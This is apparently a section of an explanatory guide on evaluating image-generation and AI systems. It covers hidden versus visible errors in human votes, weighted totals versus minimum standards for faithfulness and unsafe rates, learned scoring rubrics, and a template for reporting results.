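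### Errors that voters can and cannot see

A voter who reads that a drug is safe during pregnancy often has no way of knowing whether that is true. By contrast, a voter who compares two pictures for "two red cups to the left of a blue bottle" has all the information needed to notice a missing bottle, though some voters will not look and others will choose the prettier picture anyway.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations that users had rated and found factual claims in 12 of the responses. Nine of those contained at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much a user's rating depends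 on what they already know.

Better instructions help with visible errors much more than with hidden ones. Suppose a polished answer with an error competes with a plain, correct one. Polish adds 1 to an answer's choice utility, and an error subtracts 3, but only if the voter notices it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters who notice the error choose the polished answer 12% of the time, and voters who miss it do so 73% of the time. The table shows the polished answer's overall share of votes, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions that persuade voters never to choose an answer if they notice an error in it.

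| Voters who notice the error | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 7% |
| 20% | 61% | 58% |

The strict instructions cut the wrong answer's share of the vote by more than half when most voters notice the error, but the wrong answer still wins with 58% when few do. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of that share more precise but wouldn't lower it.

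For most image prompts, ordinary people with a checklist and enough time can provide good labels for faithfulness. Checking factual accuracy in text usually requires experts, reliable references or automated tests. For images, the clinicians' study supports rating each quality separately and reporting how often a model fails, but its failure rates and the influence of answer length have no direct equivalent.

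Some image errors are just as hard to see. Few voters could spot a wrong connection in a wiring diagram or a misplaced artery in an anatomical drawing, and they can't tell from a portrait whether the person shown agreed to be depicted. Some text errors are obvious, such as a refusal or a poem with too many lines. Evaluators should therefore ask whether voters could check each requirement in the time they had.

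Omissions are especially hard to notice in text. An image prompt usually lists the objects that should appear, so a voter can check the picture against the prompt, but a patient who asks about a headache doesn't list the warning signs that a safe answer should mention. An expert needs to list those signs before anyone reads the answers being evaluated.

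## Combine the results into a verdict

After these tests, an evaluator has at least a preference rating, a faithfulness score and an unsafe rate for each system. If one system is best on all of them, the choice is easy. If not, the evaluator can report each measure separately and leave the choice to the reader, combine the measures in a weighted sum, or set minimum standards for faithfulness and safety and then rank the remaining systems by preference.

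The table shows three invented systems. The last three columns rescale each measure so that the worst of the three systems gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

| System | Preference rating | Faithfulness | Unsafe rate | Preference, rescaled | Faithfulness, rescaled | Safety, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1180 | 0.70 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
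| Y | 1150 | 0.82 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1120 | 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

### Weighted sums

With weights of 0.6 for preference and 0.2 each for faithfulness and safety, Y scores highest at 0.66, followed by X at 0.60 and Z at 0.39. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, X scores highest at 0.70, and Y scores 0.62. If faithfulness and safety share the remaining weight equally, X scores highest when the preference weight is above about 0.64, Y when it is between about 0.15 and 0.64, and Z when it is below about 0.15.

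No calculation can settle which weights are right. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that equal weights are a judgment too. It also warns that people usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, although in a weighted sum it sets how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. With the 0.7 weights, 60 rating points are worth 0.70, while the whole 3.5-point gap in unsafe rates is worth 0.15. A lead of about 13 rating points, which means winning roughly 52% of votes, therefore makes up for the gap. Few evaluators, if asked directly, would accept 35,000 more unsafe images in every million in exchange for that lead.

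In a weighted total, the least safe system can lose at most the safety weight, however unsafe it is. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a general version of this point for software that reads invoices and bank statements, showing that a system can have a good total and still fail on a critical measure.

Rescaling makes this worse. If all three unsafe rates were ten times higher, at 40%, 5% and 6%, the rescaled values and the totals would be the same. Adding a system that comes last can also change the winner. Suppose system W has a rating of 1130, a faithfulness of 0.75 and an unsafe rate of 20%. X's 4% is no longer the worst rate, so its rescaled safety rises from 0 to 0.82. With the 0.6 weights, X's total becomes 0.76 and Y's stays at 0.66, so X wins.

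Using ranks instead of rescaled values doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length in a test with 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. Deciding each pair by a majority of the measures avoids such reversals but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers found cycles in 51 subjects. X, Y and Z don't form a cycle, since Y beats each of the others on two of the three measures.

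An evaluator can avoid the problem with W by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example by scoring an unsafe rate of zero as 1 and any rate of 5% or more as 0. However, a model can still offset a higher unsafe rate by winning more votes.

Anyone who publishes a weighted total should also show how easily the order changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use tools in financial tasks, left out each of its nine measures in turn and ranked its 13 models again, and the order hardly changed. The order of X, Y and Z is much less stable. Y wins under the 0.6 weights when all three measures are included. If one measure is dropped and the remaining weights are kept in proportion, X wins when the dropped measure is faithfulness or safety, and Z wins when it is preference.

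Readers can also choose the weight themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard that combines a safety score s with a capability score c, using a weight w that the reader sets:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0, only the safety score counts. Varying the weight w makes it easy to see whether a conclusion depends on it, but a reader can also adjust w until a favorite wins.

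A weighted total can also reward narrow improvement. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds that the plain average is among the easiest methods of combining results to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can change the ranking. The analysis assumes that training for those tasks never harms the others, which makes manipulation easier for the developer. Still, developers can raise a preference score quite easily, so giving it most of the weight encourages them to do so.

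### Minimum standards

A 1% limit on the unsafe rate rules out X, however the scores are weighted. If the evaluator also requires a faithfulness of at least 0.75, Y and Z pass, and the evaluator can choose between them by preference score. Y leads by 30 points, which means it wins about 54% of votes against Z.

Setting minimum standards still requires judgment. Raising the faithfulness standard to 0.84 leaves only Z. If the unsafe rate is also limited to 0.55%, no system passes. That can be the right verdict for a children's app, but ranking by weighted sum can never produce it, because some system always has the highest total. Lonkar argues that evaluators should fix their limits before they look at the test results. Otherwise, someone who prefers Z could choose 0.84 after seeing Y's score.

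The limit should apply to the highest rate plausible given the data, not just to the observed rate. Suppose Y's 0.5% comes from 5 unsafe images in 1,000. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 1.05%, so we can't yet conclude that Y meets the limit. If the evaluator had found 10 unsafe images in 2,000, the upper end would be 0.85%, and Y would pass. With 12 in 2,000, Z's upper end would be 0.97%, and it would pass narrowly. These calculations assume that the images are independent.

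Some tests allow no serious failures. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, caps the weighted score of any model that proposes even one seriously unsafe treatment, such as a drug the patient must not take, so a dangerous model can't rank high. For an image generator, the same rule would mostly reflect how many images were tested. A system with a true unsafe rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of producing at least one unsafe image in 100, and a 99% chance in 1,000.

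A model can also meet a limit on its overall unsafe rate while doing badly in one category. If Y's 10 unsafe images all came from 100 prompts about real people, its unsafe rate for those prompts would be 10%. The most serious categories therefore need their own limits and enough prompts to test them. The adjusted ranking of medical models had no such limits.

The main objection to minimum standards is that nearly equal systems can get opposite verdicts. With a 1% limit, a system at 0.99% passes and one at 1.01% fails, although no user would notice the difference. Developers also gain nothing by going below the limit. Publishing the measured rates beside the limit shows readers how narrow a pass or failure was. An evaluator can still use a weighted total to rank the systems that pass. Lonkar accepts totals for that purpose, but not for deciding which systems pass.

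### Scores that show their parts

Some scoring methods report several results for each image. MPS gives four scores. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a vision-language model to answer 61 yes/no questions in five groups. Each question has a weight, set by logistic regression on 44,000 human choices, and an image's total is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". The total predicted the votes in HPSv2's test set 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 itself, so reporting the separate answers reduced accuracy only slightly.

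They also used the parts to choose training pairs, keeping a pair only if one image did at least as well as the other in every group of questions. Attractiveness therefore could not make up for a mismatch with the prompt. This works for training, where a developer can throw away unclear pairs, but it gives no verdict on X, Y and Z because each beats each of the others on at least one measure.

*AutoRubric-T2I*, from May 2026, learns written rules as well as their weights. The procedure needs only 256 pairs of images with human votes:

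1. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why people chose the winner, and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. A vision-language judge checks every image against every rule. The image's score on a rule is the probability the judge gives to "yes".
3. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the votes. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of redundant rules to zero, and the software keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
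4. Gemini studies pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and writes new rules. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and the version that does best on separate votes becomes the final one.

An image's total is then

S = Σ wⱼ P(yes | rule j, prompt, image)

On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the small judge Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with experts 62.5% of the time when it used the rules. When it scored images separately without them, it agreed 26.5% of the time if ties count as errors, or 58.0% if each tie counts as half right. By the second measure, the rules added about 4.5 points. HPSv3 scored 59.4%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.4% with the rules, about the same as the 70.8% it scored without them when comparing images side by side. HPSv3 was still better at predicting its own annotators' votes, with 74.0% against 70.0% for the best version of the rules.

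The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the rules, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The table shows the image model's results on two tests of how well images follow instructions, each with short and long prompts.

| Trained on | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
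| Rules from HPSv3's votes | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore's votes | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The rules did better than the corresponding preference score in every column. In a human study, 30 graduate students each chose the best of four images for 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's margin of error, about four points, is calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. Because the choices cover only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is larger.

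### Whether learned weights restore the original problem

In the earlier example, image A was attractive but had only 60% of the requested content, while image B was plainer but complete. Suppose a method measures appeal and faithfulness separately and without error, then combines them using weights learned from the same people's votes. With enough votes, it will learn the weights those people used, and A will again beat B. The total has the same fault as an ordinary preference score, but an evaluator can now see the faithfulness scores of 60% and 100%, and can ignore the total.

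The weights printed in *AutoRubric-T2I* suggest that this happens in practice. These are some of the rules that Qwen3-VL-8B used after learning from HPSv3's votes, in shortened form:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Use realistic, sophisticated lighting and color, as specified | 1.52 |
| Put composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, such as object counts, if the image looks much better | 0.76 |
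| Include all the specific objects requested | 0.50 |
| Include all the main subjects requested | 0.10 |
| Don't leave out requested objects to make the scene prettier | 0.02 |

In the full list of 19 rules, three let good looks or technical quality excuse a departure from the prompt, and they have 21% of the total weight. The four that require the requested objects or details have 13%. These shares are only a rough guide to each rule's influence, because regression can split weight almost arbitrarily between similar rules, and a rule that every image satisfies has no effect. It is also unclear how a judge that sees one image can tell whether the image puts composition above accuracy. Even when a rule is readable, the judge may not apply it as a person would.

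Other votes and judges produced different rules. When Qwen3-VL-32B learned from PickScore's votes, one rule was that sharpness and lighting must not make up for an inaccurate subject. The most heavily weighted rule in that set concerned the texture of well-known objects, and its example was the brushed steel of a DeLorean. This suggests that 256 pairs are too few to give stable priorities.

None of the four printed sets has a rule about safety, although Gemini's instructions for explaining the votes listed safety as a consideration. As with ImageReward, the likely reason is that safety seldom decides a vote. An evaluator can reweight the existing rules but has to measure safety separately, as Zhou and colleagues do.

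Rules written for each prompt can have the same weakness. *RubricRM* writes and weights new criteria for every prompt. To create its training examples, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the image people had chosen and had it write criteria and scores. They discarded examples whose totals disagreed with the vote. If people chose an image for its looks, the criteria and scores would have to favor that image. *RationalRewards* (2026), which describes another scoring model that gives reasons, acknowledges that preference data also pass on annotators' cultural assumptions.

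Learned rules are still an improvement. The generator trained on rules from HPSv3's votes followed instructions better than the one trained on HPSv3, despite the weight those rules gave to looks, perhaps because the judge was better at checking images against prompts. For an evaluation, the separate answers are more useful than the learned total, which is best treated as another preference score.

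### The case for keeping preference scores

Two images can both meet all 30 requirements on a checklist even if one is dull and the other is beautiful. A preference score can distinguish them without anyone having to define beauty. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator for both appeal and faithfulness, they replaced PickScore with a list of questions about aesthetics. That generator won 48.3% of comparisons with the one trained on PickScore and the faithfulness checklist. The gap could be due to chance, and merging the two lists into one reward may also have affected the result. But the questions took about ten times as much computation and brought no benefit.

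Preference scores also take little compute. *AutoRubric-T2I* estimates that a score based on CLIP needs about 1.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per image, while scoring with 20 written rules needs about 5.1 × 10¹⁴, or 3,400 times as many. A developer can easily use the CLIP-based score to compare a million images every night.

The strongest argument for using votes is that they reflect what users choose. A checklist usually counts every requirement equally, but someone who asks for a cozy kitchen with a blue kettle may not care much about the kettle. If they see one picture with the kettle and one without, and choose the one without, an evaluator has little reason to call that a mistake. People also notice faults that nobody thought to put on the checklist.

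This is a good reason to use preference scores to choose between acceptable systems, but a much weaker reason to use them to decide which systems are acceptable. A preference score predicts the choices of past annotators, who may have wanted something different from the person now asking for an image of a kitchen. No fixed score marks an image as faithful enough, so a publisher can't rely on the score to confirm that the title on a book cover is spelled correctly. The score also can't show that a service follows a content policy, because the annotators' votes don't record whether either image broke the policy. Being able to collect many scores cheaply doesn't solve these problems, because the scores still measure preference.

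### A reporting template

The entries below are filled in for system Y, with invented details where the example gave none.

- **System:** Y, version of November 2026, tested with its usual filters and prompt rewriting.
- **Intended use:** illustrations for a general news site.
- **Preference:** rating 1150 ± 5, from visitors' votes on their own prompts. The developer used PickScore in training.
- **Faithfulness:** 0.82 ± 0.02 on 400 prompts from the site's editors. Name the judge and its error rates on a human-labeled sample.
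- **Safety:** 2,100 requests, 100 refusals, 2,000 images, 10 unsafe. The unsafe rate is 0.5%, with an upper limit of 0.85%. Attach the policy and give the same counts for each category and kind of prompt.
- **Standards, fixed before testing:** faithfulness of at least 0.75, and an upper limit on the unsafe rate of no more than 1%.
- **Verdict:** passes both standards, and has the highest preference rating of the systems that pass.
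- **Weighted total, if any:** the weights, the ends of each scale, and the winner when each measure is left out.

The table matches each kind of number with the claim it can support.

| Number | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | People like the annotators would probably choose this image over another for the same prompt | The image contains what the prompt asked for |
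| Arena rating | Visitors choose this system's images more often than those of lower-rated systems | The system is more faithful or safer |
| Checklist score | The images meet this share of the listed requirements, according to this judge | Users get everything they ask for this often |
| Whole-prompt pass rate | This share of images meets every listed requirement | The images are attractive |
| Unsafe rate | The system breaks this policy at about this rate on prompts like these | The rate is the same for other prompts or policies |
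| No unsafe images in n independent trials | The true rate is probably below about 3/n | The system never produces unsafe images |
| Refusal rate | Users get no image this often | The refusals were justified |
| Weighted total | The systems come in this order under these weights | The winner is acceptable on every measure |
| Pass on minimum standards | The system met the stated limits in this test | The system is safe for every use |
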